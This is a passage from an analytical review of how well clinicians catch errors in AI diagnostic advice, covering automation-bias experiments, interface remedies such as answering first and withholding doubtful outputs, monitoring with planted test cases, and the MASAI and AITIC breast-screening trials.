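However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap between the groups came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm. If the doctors would have scored 75% on their own, the flawed advice lowered scores by less than two points, and most of the gap came from the help that the other group received. If they would have scored 85%, the whole gap was harm.

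Recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice lets researchers see whether the doctor then changes it. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this design with 50 US physicians. The physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman. They answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4 and then reconsidered their answers. The researchers scored both sets of answers against clinical guidelines, so they could see whether the answers got better or worse and whether the change depended on the patient. But they used GPT-4's own advice and did not plant errors, so the trial tests whether doctors will revise a decision more than whether they can resist bad advice.

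*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a result similar to Qazi and colleagues'. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations also lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response that the trial had shown the ordinary effect of false information rather than automation bias. In their view, doctors tend to do worse when they receive wrong information about a case, whatever its source.

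Other research gives them considerable support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. In another study by the same researchers, whether the correct or the incorrect suggestions came first did not affect later decisions. The earlier finding that wrong advice is similarly harmful whether doctors attribute it to AI or to a human expert also supports them.

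A doctor might read a case closely, consider the AI's reasoning and be persuaded by it. She would be wrong, but this would not be automation bias, because she would have examined the case herself. The scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial do not show whether the doctors did this or skipped the examination. Showing that AI was the cause would also require another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

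Zwaan and her co-authors are right about what caused the loss, or at least right that the trial does not identify automation as the cause. The result still matters to hospitals that count on doctors to catch a language model's errors, because doctors with 20 hours of relevant training, who were free to ignore the model, did much worse when half of its recommendations contained errors. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors about AI's failings could help if they place special trust in machines. If any plausible suggestion can mislead them, whatever its source, they will need a way to test it against independent evidence.

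### Doctors who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians recover from misplaced trust in an AI once they see that it is wrong. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

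In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of how the AI had labelled them. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both groups. On average, they overrated it for the "highly sensitive" patients (69.5) and were close to correct for the others (51).

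In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Doctors who follow the label may not see the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. This does not fully explain why physicians believed the drug worked. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and treated the other 11, so they could compare the two groups, but they still thought the drug worked moderately well.

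Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not indicate that the AI was experimental. A real clinician would also know the patient's history and other illnesses. The physicians' treatment decisions are easier to excuse on these grounds than their ratings of the drug, because they had seen 60 outcomes by the time they rated it.

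Members of the public showed the same pattern in the same team's earlier version of the experiment, which did not explicitly say that the classification came from AI. This again suggests that the effect is broader than trust in machines. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not predict how far they followed its advice.

The results are more discouraging than those of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments with non-clinicians. Participants learned to discount a bad AI adviser if they received the correct answer after each question. Without this feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. The physicians did receive feedback, but it was harder to learn from because a single patient's recovery is only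 weak evidence about a drug. They had to combine dozens of recoveries to see that the labels meant nothing.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | Readers and material | Wrong advice | Result with wrong advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40 suggestions, after ten correct ones | Correct category: 19.8% (inexperienced), 45.5% (very experienced) | Simulated AI |
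| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists, 20 brain scans | False marks on half of the scans | Trainees' follow-up MRI recommendations rose from 9 to 21; neuroradiologists' ratings did not change significantly | Three readers per level; mainly false alarms |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students and 40 radiographers, 21 limb examinations | 9 of 21 examinations | Accuracy fell by 9.6 points (students) and 4.3 points (qualified) | Phones and home computers; very low starting accuracy |
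| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents, 15 written breast cases | Half of the estimates | Correct management: 45.3% (junior), 89.3% (senior) | No images; no group without AI |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists, lung tissue | 120 of 5,264 observations | 12 harmful adoptions | Leaves out errors that the pathologist would have made anyway |
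| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors, six written cases | Three of six cases, in one group | Score 14 points lower than with sound advice | No group without AI |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians, 60 fictitious patients each | Labels that carried no information | Physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more and rated the drug higher for them | Invented disease, no other clinical information |

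The experiments counted different things, so averaging their results would be a mistake. A rating that moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is a much smaller failure than a missed biopsy.

The formula for accuracy after a check can be applied roughly to the breast cases. Senior residents corrected 89.3% of the wrong recommendations and departed from 9.3% of the right ones. At those rates, their check would reduce errors only if the software were right less than about 91% of the time. Junior residents corrected 45.3% of the wrong recommendations and departed from 22.7% of the right ones, which lowers the limit to about 67%. These numbers come from 15 invented cases and should not guide any real decision.

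### What experience protects against

Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in every imaging experiment that compared levels of experience, although the difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers was not statistically significant. This is probably because experts can compare the AI's answer with their own. A neuroradiologist who has seen many harmless arterial loops recognises one that the AI has wrongly marked, while a trainee who was already unsure about the vessel has less reason to reject the mark.

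It is less clear how much protection this gives. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected fewer than half of the errors, while the senior residents given written breast cases chose the right category 85% of the time despite wrong estimates. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The written cases already described the findings, and a resident's answer counted as correct if it fell into the right one of three broad groups. The AI's errors were also large, so they may have been easy to notice. Experience is likely to help less when the image is ambiguous and the wrong answer is close to the right one.

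The experience that matters also seems to be experience with the particular task. The physicians who treated the invented disease had worked for an average of 13.1 years in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second, but they had no knowledge of the disease to draw on and still followed meaningless labels. By contrast, the senior residents had only a few years of training, but it included a placement in breast imaging. These comparisons support defining a specialist by the ability to interpret the case without AI, as the American College of Radiology does, and give little reason to rely on seniority in general.

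Greater resistance to AI advice is a disadvantage when the AI is right. In a study of AI for retinal images, reported in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions when they disagreed with the AI's leading diagnosis, while experts changed 42.6%. Of all the decisions that participants left unchanged, 3.5% were correct rejections of a wrong suggestion, and 19.5% were wrong answers that they missed the chance to correct. These two figures combine trainees and experts, so they do not show how often experts were wrong to resist. But if an AI is usually right, doctors should give way in many of their disagreements with it.

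None of these studies randomly assigned experience, and most of the groups were tiny. Senior readers may differ from juniors in confidence or views on AI as well as in skill. The results were consistent in direction, so experience probably helps protect against wrong AI advice, but none of the experiments measured this effect precisely.

### From the laboratory to practice

In most of the experiments with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the AI advice was wrong. Hospitals would not keep using a product with that error rate for long. The results could be biased in either direction. Participants who keep meeting errors may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. But researchers can choose unusually misleading errors, and participants may check less carefully because no patient is at risk.

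Results were milder in a study that used a working product and ordinary cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents to assess 112 consecutive diagnostic mammography examinations, first alone and then, four weeks later, with a commercial AI. The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and overall the changes brought them modestly closer to two experts' opinion. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, residents identified 72.0% alone and 82.3% on the second reading.

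No group reread the images without AI, so some of that improvement may have come from looking a second time. The residents could also see their original answers, which probably discouraged changes. The effect on confidence is more worrying. Confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and usually rose. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, discussing the same study, note that when only the confidence changed, residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time. They had become surer without finding anything new in the image. A hospital's data would not show this change, because the recorded category stayed the same, and a reader who feels surer has less reason to ask a colleague for another opinion.

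Written cases resemble clinical practice less than images do. In practice, a doctor talks to the patient, orders tests and can change her mind over several days. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed written cases. Doctors in that study received AI suggestions during live consultations with simulated patients and still showed signs of over-reliance, so the problem is not confined to written cases.

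*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for the effect in consultations with real patients. In this randomised trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. If they had been copying it, their clinical notes should have differed systematically from those of specialists who did not receive one. There was no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that specialists were not misled by errors, because a few wrong assessments could mislead them without changing the general character of thousands of notes. The trial did not introduce errors to test this.

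The clearest evidence of harm in practice concerns a much older technology, the computer interpretation that many machines print on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians still rejected a larger share of the errors than most groups did in the laboratory. They could check the label against the tracing, and atrial fibrillation is a condition that doctors often see.

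## Ways of arranging the check so that errors are caught

Hospitals and software makers can decide when a clinician sees an AI output, which outputs she sees and what information comes with them. Each choice could raise her correction rate, but it could also raise her overturn rate or use up the time the software saves. Researchers have tested most of these arrangements only on stored images or written cases.

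### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

If the software hides its result until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, she has to examine the case herself, without an AI answer to anchor on. The record also shows whether she changed her diagnosis after seeing the result.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who answered before seeing an AI's diagnoses with doctors who answered afterwards. The 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs and criticise both. Those who answered first used conventional resources and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw the AI first. The three-point difference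 between the groups could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first. It took 723 seconds once the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, so doctors generally gained by deferring to it. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial provides little evidence about whether answering first helps doctors catch errors.

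Everett and colleagues also noticed the AI anchoring on doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat before the AI gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. An AI's agreement is poor confirmation if it has already read the doctor's answer. A language model should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, even if the doctor sees it only after answering. Software that reads only the image does not have this problem.

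Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared having clinicians make a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is the research behind Columbia DBMI's account of doctors deferring more when the AI went first. In it, 153 primary care physicians each named skin diseases from 12 photographs, using an AI that was wrong about one time in five. Some gave a diagnosis and then saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's first and later reconsidered without it. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, but the researchers report worse results from the AI-first order when the AI was wrong, and call this clear evidence for having the clinician go first.

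That claim is too strong for the physicians. The effect was largest among those who received a written explanation with the diagnosis, where the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the AI gave its diagnosis first. But each of the study's eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. Having clinicians record their own opinion first is still a sensible precaution when they are about as good as the software, because their independent view is then worth protecting.

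### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

Software can also withhold the outputs most likely to mislead. A 2023 experiment examined this with 40 clinicians and 200 knee MRI scans. The clinicians looked for a rupture of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI scored each scan from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a rupture.

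With the AI, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their average reading time fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, and that clinicians corrected two-thirds of its errors while wrongly changing fewer than 1% of its correct outputs. In this experiment, clinicians checking the AI's outputs were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. But when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had diagnosed correctly without it, the clinician gave a wrong answer with it about a quarter of the time.

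When the AI's score fell between about 0.10 and 0.88, as it did for 16 of the 200 scans, the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. The researchers estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 scans by substituting the answers clinicians had given without it. Out of 8,000 diagnoses, the number in which the AI misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while the number in which it corrected one fell only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell from 290 to 265, lowering the error rate from 3.6% to 3.3%.

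That is a small gain, and the true figure may be smaller. The researchers used the same answers to choose the range and to estimate its benefit, and no clinician read the scans under the new rule. Withholding advice on 8% of scans would probably lose little of the time saved, though these may have been the slower scans to read. The best range differed between knee specialists and other clinicians, so one setting would not suit everyone. A hospital would also have to make sure nobody mistook a withheld result for a normal one.

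### Confidence signals and accuracy reminders

Software can show a doubtful output with a warning instead of hiding it. In the knee experiment, each AI diagnosis came with a confidence figure and a colour, and the researchers had told clinicians not to rely on the AI when confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often in a range of scores where the displayed confidence was only 25%. The clinicians may have been unsure about these scans too, in which case the warning gave them reason to doubt the AI without helping them find the right answer.

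General warnings have also failed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, reports better results with a more elaborate signal. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. The signal combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers averaged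 ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who received both the reminder and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because general warnings had failed before and it marked which recommendations to doubt. It was in effect a second opinion from three other models, so its value in practice depends on whether they detect the first model's errors. They may do so easily when a researcher has inserted the error, but much less often when a misleading case leads all the models to the same mistake. A green light on a shared mistake could make physicians more confident in it. The signal takes moments to read, but the hospital has to run three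 more models for every case.

### Explanations

In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, explanations from a systematically biased AI did not improve clinicians' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Developers have long hoped that explanations would help clinicians tell good reasons from bad ones, and regulatory guidance encouraged their use. The study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, asked clinicians in 13 US states to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time on their own, 61.7% with the biased AI, and 63.9% when the biased AI also explained its output.

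Explanations can also make people accept an output faster. *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports a 2024 study of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations highlight the part of the image that led to the diagnosis, and global explanations show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with local explanations, which appear to have encouraged them to agree with the AI without helping them recognise its errors.

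Other studies found that explanations improved accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone, regardless of their experience. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases with images and brief histories. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

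Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the share of its diagnoses that were correct from 75% to 80%, so some of the 7.2-point advantage over a diagnosis without the reasoning may have come from better advice. That advantage also lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists.

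Xu and colleagues compared experts with the public in a study of skin images. They tested a bare diagnosis with a confidence figure, a heatmap, a set of similar images and a written explanation from a language model. Among 623 members of the public distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles, the written explanation changed accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

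The physicians had a harder task, naming a disease from a wide range of possibilities. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The written explanation brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

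Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong AI diagnoses barely lowered their accuracy. But without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of the images. At that rate, the average physician would have correctly named about 0.3 of the two or three diseases that the AI got wrong, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The result does not show that a specialist who usually gets the diagnosis right would keep to it when given a fluent explanation for a different one.

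### Training

Training appeals to hospitals because it takes hours, is done once, and adds no time to each case. It could also fill gaps in clinicians' knowledge, since two-thirds of those in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

Training has not been enough to prevent harm from wrong advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour course but still did worse with flawed recommendations than with sound ones. The traffic-light trial required at least ten hours of training, according to its ClinicalTrialsFinder entry. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the results can't show how much the training helped, and the gap might have been larger without it.

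The knee researchers showed clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses before the test. In interviews afterwards, all 20 interviewees denied that the AI had misled them, although misleading AI diagnoses accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes in the AI-assisted readings. They knew that the AI made errors but did not notice that they had accepted some of them. Showing each clinician which wrong outputs she had accepted would address this more directly than a lecture on AI's limits. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that took a step in that direction by combining a lecture with a chatbot exercise.

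### A second human reader

A second reader can catch an error that the first accepted. If each reader would correct 60% of the AI's errors, together they would catch 84% if their failures were unrelated. They rarely are, because readers tend to struggle with the same difficult images, and a wrong mark may mislead both if both see it. To get most of the benefit, a hospital should hide the first reader's decision from the second and, ideally, the AI output as well.

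Reading everything twice roughly doubles the specialist time. Xu and colleagues suggest a less time-consuming version, in which the software flags a case for a second human opinion when its advice substantially changes the clinician's initial assessment. This only works if the clinician has recorded that assessment. Even if every change of category had triggered a second opinion, the residents who used a commercial mammography AI would have sent only about one reading in ten to a colleague.

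The rule would miss any error that the clinician and the AI both made, because nothing would change. To estimate how often this happens, a hospital would need to send a second reader a random sample of the cases where the clinician and the AI agreed.

### Deferral

These remedies all keep a clinician involved in every case, whereas deferral lets the AI read some cases autonomously. A rule, usually based on the AI's confidence, sends each case either to the AI, whose result stands, or to a clinician, who decides. Withholding doubtful advice, as in the knee experiment, also leaves uncertain cases to the clinician, but the clinician still reviews the rest. Sorting screening mammograms by risk, with nobody reading the lowest-risk images, is a form of deferral.

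Let *s* be the share of cases that the AI keeps, *a* its accuracy on those cases, and *h* the clinician's accuracy on the cases sent to her. Then:

accuracy under deferral = *s·a* + (1 − *s*)*h*

If she reviewed the AI's share too, the break-even overturn rate would again be *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *c* is her correction rate on those cases. Above that rate, deferral is more accurate than review.

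In an invented example, the AI keeps 800 of 1,000 scans and is wrong about four of them. If a clinician reviewed all 800, corrected half of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs, she would fix two errors and add about eight, leaving about ten errors compared with four under deferral. If she wrongly changed only 0.1% of the correct outputs, about three errors would remain, one fewer than under deferral, but she would have to read 800 scans to prevent that one error. That might still be worthwhile if the error was a missed cancer.

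The comparison assumes that the rule sends the right cases to the AI. If the AI makes a confident error, like the one in the limb X-ray experiment, nobody reviews it. Ideally the rule would also take account of where people do better, which a rule based only on the AI's confidence could miss. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to outperform people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image.

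Deferral saves more specialist time than any of the other arrangements, but it leaves the specialist with mostly difficult cases. That might keep her alert, or it might tire her and weaken her sense of what normal looks like, so her accuracy on an ordinary mixture of cases would not be a safe estimate of *h*.

### Monitoring the people who check

Under any arrangement, a hospital can only know whether its clinicians catch errors by measuring how often they do. The most direct way is to plant test cases. The hospital takes old images with a known diagnosis, attaches wrong AI outputs to some of them and mixes them into the ordinary list. The share of wrong outputs that a clinician corrects estimates her correction rate. The hospital also needs old cases with correct outputs to estimate her overturn rate. The wrong outputs should include missing marks as well as false ones.

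If a radiologist corrects 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated correction rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. At one planted error every two working days, 50 would take 100 working days. Results for a whole department would be available sooner, but one reader who accepts everything could go unnoticed in them. The planted cases must look like current ones, or readers will recognise them and check only those carefully. The hospital also has to keep the resulting reports out of real patients' records. Planting errors could itself improve checking, since readers would see errors more often, but then the measured rate would apply only while the programme continued.

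Records of how often clinicians change AI outputs are easier to collect, because software can do it automatically. They can reveal a very weak check. If local testing shows that the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and a reader changes five outputs in 1,000, she has corrected at most 10% of the errors. A higher number is harder to interpret, because a reader who changed 50 outputs might have corrected every error or spoiled 50 correct results. To tell which happened, the hospital has to follow up a sample of changed and unchanged cases, using biopsies, later scans or independent readers. Setting a target for the number of changes would be a mistake, because a reader could meet it by overturning correct outputs.

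A minimum reading time can stop someone from signing a report before they could have looked at the images, but time is otherwise a poor measure of care. In the knee experiment, specialists took 8.8 seconds per scan without AI and were right 96.5% of the time, while orthopaedic doctors without specialist sports training took 16.1 seconds and were right 79.0% of the time. A long minimum would slow the best readers, and anyone who wanted to skip the check could leave the image open and do something else. A sudden fall in one person's usual reading time may be a more useful warning, especially if that person also starts changing fewer outputs.

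### Use with real patients

The tests of answer order, selective advice, warnings and explanations described here all used stored images or written cases. Some of the material came from real patients, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The physicians diagnosing skin diseases could not examine the patient or take a history, and the readers of knee scans looked for one type of injury on 200 scans in a row.

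One monitoring method has been used in live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for copying by training a program to tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. The program did little better than guessing. A hospital could repeat this test without planting errors, but the test would miss occasional lapses.

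Independent reading has also been used with real patients, at the breast screening centre that hid the AI result from its first readers. But the centre also added extra review by senior readers, so the effect of each change cannot be separated in its results. A hospital could test one change at a time by using the method of the LungIMPACT chest X-ray trial, which switched AI prioritisation on and off by day. On some randomly chosen days, it might hide the AI result until the radiologist had recorded an opinion, and on the others show it immediately. It could then compare the correction and overturn rates using planted cases.

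## Breast screening with fewer or no human readings

Breast screening has produced the best evidence on what happens when fewer people check an image. Programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms, most of which are normal, and many countries have too few radiologists to read them. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each woman's images. Spain's AITIC trial tested a system in which software alone would clear nearly two-thirds of women.

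### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend double reading because a second radiologist finds some cancers that the first misses. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the 2023 safety analysis of MASAI by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, estimated the gain at 4.4 cancers per 10,000 women screened.

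If the readers see something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. In doubtful cases, two radiologists may first hold a consensus meeting. Most recalled women do not have cancer. With ordinary double reading in MASAI, the programme recalled 194 of every 10,000 women and found cancer in 50.

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. Some were not visible on the earlier mammogram, but Lång and colleagues report that 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs on it.

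The interval cancer rate is a better test of a new way of reading than the number of cancers found at screening. A programme can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, which is called overdiagnosis. A fall in interval cancers means the programme caught tumours that would soon have become apparent. Measuring the interval cancer rate takes years of follow-up and very many women, because these cancers are rare.

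### How a risk score decides who reads an image

Both trials used version 1.7 of Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. About a tenth of examinations are meant to get each score, but the cancers are heavily concentrated at the highest scores. Lång and colleagues report these results for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group. The software failed to score the examinations of 306 of these women, which had ordinary double reading.

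| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In MASAI, one radiologist read images that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious regions, which radiologists looked at after reading the image without them. It flagged roughly the 1% of women with the highest scores as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Of the 490 women it flagged, 136 had cancer.

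Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists know the AI score before reading the image. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. This looks risky, given how strongly wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists in the mammography experiment, but Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had caused no harmful automation bias, because false positives did not increase. However, that is evidence only about commission errors. If a low score makes a radiologist look less carefully, she will make omission errors, some of which will appear later as interval cancers.

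### MASAI: one reader for most women

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with no significant increase in recalls.

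The final results came in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method passed narrowly. A press text from *The Lancet*, republished as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes the result as a 12% reduction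 in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. That is too strong, because the difference of 82 cases against 93 could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but those comparisons rest on even smaller numbers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise would therefore have appeared with no reduction in interval cancers.

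The 76 extra cancers may still matter, because many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and finding these earlier could spare women harsher treatment. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of that increase was in high-grade disease and none was in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry but does not rule it out.

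MASAI supports dropping the second reader for most women when the remaining reader is experienced and has this software. None of this is evidence for releasing mammograms unread. A radiologist read every woman's images in MASAI, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. In the press text that ecancer republished, Gommers says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because the method still needs at least one radiologist.

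### AITIC: no reader for most women

The AITIC trial tested a larger change in 31,301 women in the Córdoba screening programme between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, images scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues report the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

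AITIC used a paired design, in which every examination went through both the AI strategy and ordinary double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone. The researchers could therefore count the cancers that double reading found among images the software would have cleared. In an earlier study, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, however, the radiologists used the software when looking for cancers. Only one of the 108 cancers found was in the software's low-risk group, but if a low-risk rating led the radiologists to overlook a cancer, nobody would have counted it as one of the software's misses.

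The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2%, but it also raised recalls by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers had agreed to accept an increase in recalls of up to 5%. The whole confidence interval is above that limit, so the AI strategy clearly failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

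The table shows both trials' results as counts per 10,000 women, calculated from the published figures. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. MASAI's readings include those at consensus meetings.

| Per 10,000 women | MASAI, double reading | MASAI, AI strategy | AITIC, double reading | AITIC, AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 20,747 | 11,547 | 20,000 | 7,274 |
| Women with no human reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,363 |
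| Women recalled | 194 | 209 | 480 | 551 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 145 | 146 | 416 | 478 |
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| Interval cancers | 17.6 | 15.5 | Not measured | Not measured |

For every 10,000 women screened, MASAI's method saved about 9,200 readings and found 14 more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. AITIC's method saved about 12,700 readings and found 10 more cancers, but recalled another 62 women who did not have cancer.

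### The cost of leaving low-risk images unread

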